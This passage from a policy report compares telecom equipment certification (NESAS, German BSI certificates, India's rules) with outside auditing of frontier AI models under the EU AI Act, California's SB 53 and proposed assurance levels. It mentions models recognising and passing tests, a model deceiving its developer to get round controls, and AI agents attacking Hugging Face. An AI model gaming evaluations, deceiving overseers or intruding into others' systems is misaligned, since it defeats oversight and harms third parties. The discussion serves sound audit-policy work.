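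A workable arrangement is to run a short set of automated tests after every change and a full audit when the weights change substantially. The short set should include a test for every fault that earlier audits found, just as a telecom vendor might add a regression test after a root-cause analysis. Someone other than the developer should keep some of these tests secret, or the developer could train the model to pass those particular tests.

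These steps depend on the auditor knowing when something has changed, so the contract should require the provider to report each change listed in the table before it takes effect, or immediately afterwards for an emergency repair. It should also give the audit result an expiry date, perhaps six months away, in case the provider fails to report a change and the identity tests miss it.

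## Certificates and legal duties

Most people who rely on an audit never see its tests and must draw their conclusions from a list entry, a certificate or a line in a press release. GSMA states that NESAS does not certify vendors or products.

### What a NESAS result means

GSMA's public results include Huawei's UDM, version 23.0.0, which the laboratory atsec finished evaluating in March 2023. Atsec's *NESAS Product Evaluations* lists two SCAS documents for the evaluation, the general catalogue (TS 33.117) and the one for the UDM (TS 33.514). The result therefore means that an authorised laboratory tested that one version against those two documents and checked evidence that Huawei had used its audited processes to build it.

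The lists omit some information that buyers need. atsec gives the numbers of the SCAS documents but not their versions, so a reader cannot tell which token cases the laboratory ran. The full evaluation report must include the versions, but atsec's list includes no public document for any of its 17 evaluations under GSMA's scheme.

GSMA's list contains two earlier versions of the same UDM, 20.3.0 and 21.1.0, each tested by a different laboratory. An operator running a version between 21.1.0 and 23.0.0 has no result for it. ZTE's UDM, version 7.20, appears twice, once from a Chinese laboratory in January 2021 and once from Palindrome Technologies that May. There may be a good reason, such as a customer who wanted a second opinion. But the list has no entries for failed evaluations, so it can't show whether any vendor has had a product retested after it failed.

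Two entries can also represent very different amounts of testing. atsec finished evaluating Huawei's policy function in the same month as the UDM, but lists only the general catalogue for the policy function. GSMA warns that such an evaluation might miss threats specific to the function.

GSMA also says which attackers it has in mind. The SCAS tests assume someone with more than basic ability but less than an attacker with significant skills and resources. Other limits apply to every NESAS result, as GSMA explains in its framework document:

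- The scheme cannot guarantee that a product has no backdoor or other undocumented function.
- It does not cover the security of connections between different products.
- It does not cover the security of a network from end to end.
- It does not replace an operator's or a country's own requirements.

A process audit produces a separate result. GSMA (2025) summarises a May 2025 audit of Ericsson's packet core, with a tick against each requirement and the auditors' judgement that the processes comply for the named products. The summary cites version 3.0 of the audit documents in one place but compliance with version 2.3 in another, so it is unclear which set of requirements Ericsson met.

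### What a certificate adds

GSMA designed NESAS so that a country wanting certificates could reuse the whole scheme and add only a certification body. Germany has done this, and on 1 April 2026 its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified an NRF made by the American company Mavenir.

The certificate applies only to version CC 24.4.2 p4, in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, and only together with the full certification report. BSI (2026) also states that the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty of the product.

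atsec tested this NRF against the general catalogue and TS 33.518, the SCAS document for the NRF. MITRE pointed out in 2025 that TS 33.518 had no test of how an NRF checks the details in a token request. Whether the evaluation covered that check depends on which version of the document atsec used and on any tests that BSI added, so a buyer has to look in the certification report.

In an announcement that Pipeline republished as *Mavenir Receives 5G Packet Core Network Function Certification*, Mavenir says the certificate confirms that the NRF meets the requirements for use as a critical component in German public networks. This concerns permission to use the product, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the product is secure, which BSI does not claim.

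### Voluntary and compulsory schemes

| Scheme | Status | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| GSMA's NESAS scheme | Running | Nobody by law, though an operator can make it a condition of purchase |
| EU 5G certification scheme | In preparation | Nobody, unless EU or national law makes it compulsory |
| Germany's BSI NESAS | Running | Suppliers of critical core components for public 5G networks, before first use |
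| India's telecom security testing | Running, in phases | Suppliers of the categories of equipment that the government has listed |

The European Commission asked ENISA to prepare a 5G scheme in 2021. In early 2025, Mancini and colleagues described the three-part plan that ENISA was finalising: NESAS for network equipment, a GSMA accreditation scheme for SIM production and management, and Common Criteria (an older international standard for evaluating IT products) for embedded SIMs.

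In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which the EU adopts cybersecurity certification schemes. By then the EU had adopted only one, a general scheme based on Common Criteria. The legal framework for the 5G scheme may therefore change before anyone can use the scheme.

The proposal also covers what CMS's *Der CSA2* calls "non-technical" risks, such as dependence on a supplier or influence over it, which product tests do not measure. In July 2024, BSI's *Certified products according to NESAS CCS-GI* listed only one valid certificate, for a base station made by the Chinese company ZTE. That same month, the German government and the country's operators agreed to remove Huawei's and ZTE's components from 5G cores by the end of 2026. The two decisions were compatible because BSI had judged a tested version of a base station, while the government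 had judged whether to depend on two suppliers.

India's rules are compulsory. The National Centre for Communication Security, part of the telecoms ministry, publishes its own requirements, known as ITSARs, which draw on 3GPP's documents. Designated laboratories test equipment against them, and the centre issues the certificate. The government has phased in the duty by product category, beginning with internet routers and Wi-Fi equipment, so suppliers have to check the current list. The ITSARs go further than SCAS in places. For example, they can require a vendor to make source code available for review at the laboratory or another agreed location.

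### Germany's compulsory certificates

German law has required certificates for critical 5G components since 1 January 2026. BSI's *Public 5G Networks* explains that these components must be certified before they are first used in a public network. For 3GPP core functions, BSI accepts only its own NESAS programme, which it revised in July 2025.

Mavenir's certificate, the first for a 5G core function, came three months after the duty began. In *NESAS CCS-GI* (2025), Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, had warned that there were only three approved test centres and that networks might be technically "frozen" as they stood at the end of 2025. It pointed out that vendors usually update their core software every three months, while certification takes a long time.

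The effect depends heavily on what counts as "first use". The draft security catalogue discussed in Bitkom's *Überarbeitung des Katalogs von Sicherheitsanforderungen* (2026) would not require certificates for components already in service. But Bitkom interprets "first use" as including software updates to existing products, and wants the authorities to confirm this. If Bitkom is right, a vendor with quarterly releases could need a decision on each one. A slow decision on a security patch would leave the network exposed to a fault the vendor had already fixed.

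Bitkom represents companies that would bear the cost, so its predictions should be treated with some caution. The late first certificate is also weak evidence of a freeze, because operators could keep using what they had. Still, BSI responded to some of the concerns with a revised programme that can take existing test environments into account and match the tests to the product's security features. Mavenir's certification report includes an annex on minor updates, which suggests that some small changes don't need a new certificate.

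Another objection also applies to AI. A core vendor often supplies only the application, while each operator chooses the virtualisation software beneath it. Bitkom complains that the scheme requires certificates for particular combinations, so much the same product has to be tested several times, and it wants the application certified separately. This would be cheaper, but it would miss faults that appear only when the parts are combined, as three did when Anthropic ran Claude on different hardware.

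### Salt Typhoon and SK Telecom

SCAS does not cover how operators run their networks. Two recent cases show how much can go wrong in network operation, but neither shows that certification failed or that more certification would have helped.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into telecom companies in the United States and many other countries. In August 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies said in a joint advisory that the attackers had considerable success exploiting publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. The agencies had not seen them use a previously unknown vulnerability. A White House official said that in one case a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers.

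A vendor can issue a patch, but the operator has to install it. The operator also decides how much one account can control. These attacks mostly targeted routers, not service-based interfaces. A state-sponsored group also has more skill and resources than the attacker GSMA assumes in its tests.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, discovered in April 2025 that attackers had taken subscriber data from its home subscriber server, the 4G counterpart of the UDM. Government investigators found 33 kinds of malware on 28 servers, some of it dating from 2021. They counted almost 27 million stolen subscriber identifiers. The company had found malware on some servers in 2022 but did not report it, although the law required it to.

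The investigators also found server passwords stored in plain text. SK Telecom had not encrypted the secret keys that authenticate its subscribers' SIM cards, although GSMA recommended encrypting them and the country's other two network operators did. The privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won.

South Korea's scheme for information security and privacy management had certified some of SK Telecom's customer systems, but not the mobile network that held the SIM keys. The regulator recommended extending the certificate to that network. A customer who knew only that SK Telecom was "certified" would have had no reason to suspect that the network was excluded.

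### Do certified products have fewer faults?

No published evidence appears to show that products with a NESAS result have fewer vulnerabilities than similar products without one. GSMA lists only successful evaluations, and many telecom faults never become public. If certified products did have fewer faults, that might be because the vendors that apply were already more careful, rather than because of the certificate.

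In *sec-certs* (2024), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues matched thousands of Common Criteria certificates with public vulnerability records and found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is a correlation among certified products, so it can't show whether certification itself made products more secure. Certified products can also have serious faults. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon chips, many of them certified under Common Criteria, generated weak encryption keys. As a result, Estonia had to suspend the digital functions of about 760,000 identity cards.

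Laboratories could, with little effort, supply better evidence by publishing how many faults vendors repaired during evaluation and how serious those faults were. Repairs prompted by failed tests are a direct benefit of evaluation, but at present the public never hears of them. Researchers could also compare how many faults are reported in the first two years after evaluated and unevaluated releases of the same product.

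For now, the case for telecom certificates rests on two plausible mechanisms, though how often either occurs is unknown. A laboratory that sends an expired token will catch a UDM that accepts it, and a vendor that has to prepare for the test may fix the fault beforehand.

### What the law requires of AI developers

No law in the EU or California requires a certificate for a frontier model. The rules concern access, disclosure and the reporting of incidents:

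| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the Act | Expected for systemic risks, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers must disclose how far they used it |
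| US FRONTIER Act | A bill, so it creates no duties | None required unless it passes |
| Paris Call | A political pledge | Promised "where appropriate" |

Article 92 is the closest of these to an auditor's right of entry. It allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance. The office can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can request access to the model through APIs or other suitable technical means, including source code, but must give reasons and set a deadline.

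Because the Act names APIs, the Commission can use a model's API as a tool of enforcement. An ordinary API account would not give it versions of the model without safety training, which even the lowest level of access proposed by Charnock and colleagues includes. The Act's phrase about other technical means gives the Commission grounds to request those versions too, though a provider could dispute how far the phrase extends.

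The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider does not have to pass an Article 92 evaluation before releasing a model, and receives no certificate afterwards.

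The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides for more regular testing. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. Signatories may often be able to use the second exception while there are so few evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but still has to comply with the Act.

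The code also expects signatories to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against good-faith testing. This provides part of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, though the company still chooses the researchers.

### SB 53 and the incidents it leaves out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on their assessments. It doesn't require an audit. Developers also have to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

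1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

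A serious intrusion that injures nobody can therefore fall outside the definition. Goyal and colleagues report that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting. METR's investigators entered OpenAI with the company's agreement. The state has little chance to decide whether to investigate an incident that does not have to be reported.

The EU's code has a broader list of reportable incidents, covering serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. A first report is due within five days. As written, the code covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than SB 53 does, although people could still dispute whether a breach was serious enough or whether the code applied to a model under test.

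A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares the emergency office from receiving far more reports than it could read, as would happen if developers had to report every prompt that got past a filter. But lawmakers could include any case in which a model breaks into a third party's system without permission and still keep the number of reports manageable.

Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. Until Congress passes it, these audits depend on state law and voluntary agreements.

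The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is even looser. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A buyer could ask a signatory what testing it considers appropriate, but the signature is not evidence that any testing has taken place.

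### Assurance levels for AI audits

None of these instruments gives buyers a simple way to compare audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, and therefore how thorough it has to be.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with some access to non-public information, and roughly matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors get more access, examine the company's wider practices and rely less on its own statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

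The higher levels move towards continuous checks. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, which could make it strong enough to support an international treaty. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level, and reaching it will take research as well as money.

A high level is easy to mistake for a good result:

| | NESAS result | AI Assurance Level |
|---|---|---|
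| What it describes | Whether a product or process met listed requirements | How far a reader can trust the audit's conclusions |
| Subject | One release, and the vendor's processes | A company's systems, practices and claims about safety and security |
| Grades | One set of requirements, with no higher tier | AAL-1 to AAL-4 |
| Bad outcome | A failed test or a non-compliant process | Possible at any level |
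| Deception by the company | Some checks, but no guarantee against hidden functions | Resistance increases with the level |

Auditors could conclude from an AAL-2 audit that a company's safeguards were poor, or find no problem in an AAL-1 audit because they had not looked very far. An "AAL-2" label would mislead anyone who took it for a safety rating, so a company should never advertise the level without the audit's conclusion.

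NESAS doesn't correspond exactly to any level on this scale. Like AAL-2, it examines how a company works as well as what it makes. It also requires auditors to check the vendor's statements against evidence. But both the audit and the product test are limited in time, and neither is designed to catch a vendor determined to deceive. A NESAS laboratory does, however, have far more exact requirements to test against than any AI auditor. Greater access to a company makes an auditor's conclusions more reliable only if the auditor also knows what would count as a failure.

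A shared scale could also show readers at a glance that METR's November review of Anthropic, with its much greater access, deserves more weight than the October one.

### The case for certifying models now

A hospital or small business cannot run its own tests on a frontier model. Without a certificate, it has to rely on the developer's reputation or on a technical report that few of its staff could judge. A certificate would at least let the buyer ask every supplier for the same evidence.

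Compulsory certification would also help evaluators get access. They now depend on an invitation, but a developer that needed a certificate to sell its product would have to open its systems to some evaluator. Certification could start before the tests are perfect. 3GPP was still correcting basic faults in its test catalogue years after laboratories began using it, and the laboratories' experience helped reveal those faults.

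The case against is strongest for a model's behaviour. Suppose a share $\pi$ of models have a serious fault, and the tests miss a fraction $m$ of those models. If every sound model passes, the chance that a certified model has the fault is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}$$

If 30% of models are faulty before testing ($\pi = 30\%$), a test that misses one faulty model in five lowers the share of faulty models to about 8% among those that pass. A test that misses nine in ten lowers it only to 28%, but the certificate would look the same. The miss rate $m$ should be low for a check of expired API keys, but it is unknown for a test that a model can recognise.

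Buyers may also read a narrow certificate broadly, as the SK Telecom case suggests. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This certification resembles a NESAS process audit, and a large customer could reasonably ask for it. Someone who had never read the standard could easily take "certified AI" to mean that Claude gives safe answers, but the certification is not evidence that any version of Claude does.

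German telecom companies already worry about certifying quarterly releases, and AI models would be harder to certify because their providers can change a filter or a system prompt at any time. Retesting after every change would delay repairs, but without it the certificate would apply to a product the certifier had never tested. Once a certificate became valuable, developers would also have a strong reason to train their models to pass its tests.

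These objections are weaker for some parts of the system around the model. A certifier could already test whether an endpoint rejects withdrawn keys, keeps two customers' files apart and blocks tools that a user has not authorised. It could also certify that a provider has a working process for handling vulnerabilities. Each certificate would need to state exactly what it covers, when it expires and, prominently, what the laboratory did not test.

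A general certificate that a model is safe should wait until auditors can estimate how often their behaviour tests miss a serious fault. Until then, a dated report listing failure rates, access terms and omissions is more useful to the buyer. Such a report is harder to read than a certificate, and a small customer may need a regulator or trade association to interpret it. Interpreting reports is a better use of that body's authority than issuing certificates with an unknown error rate.
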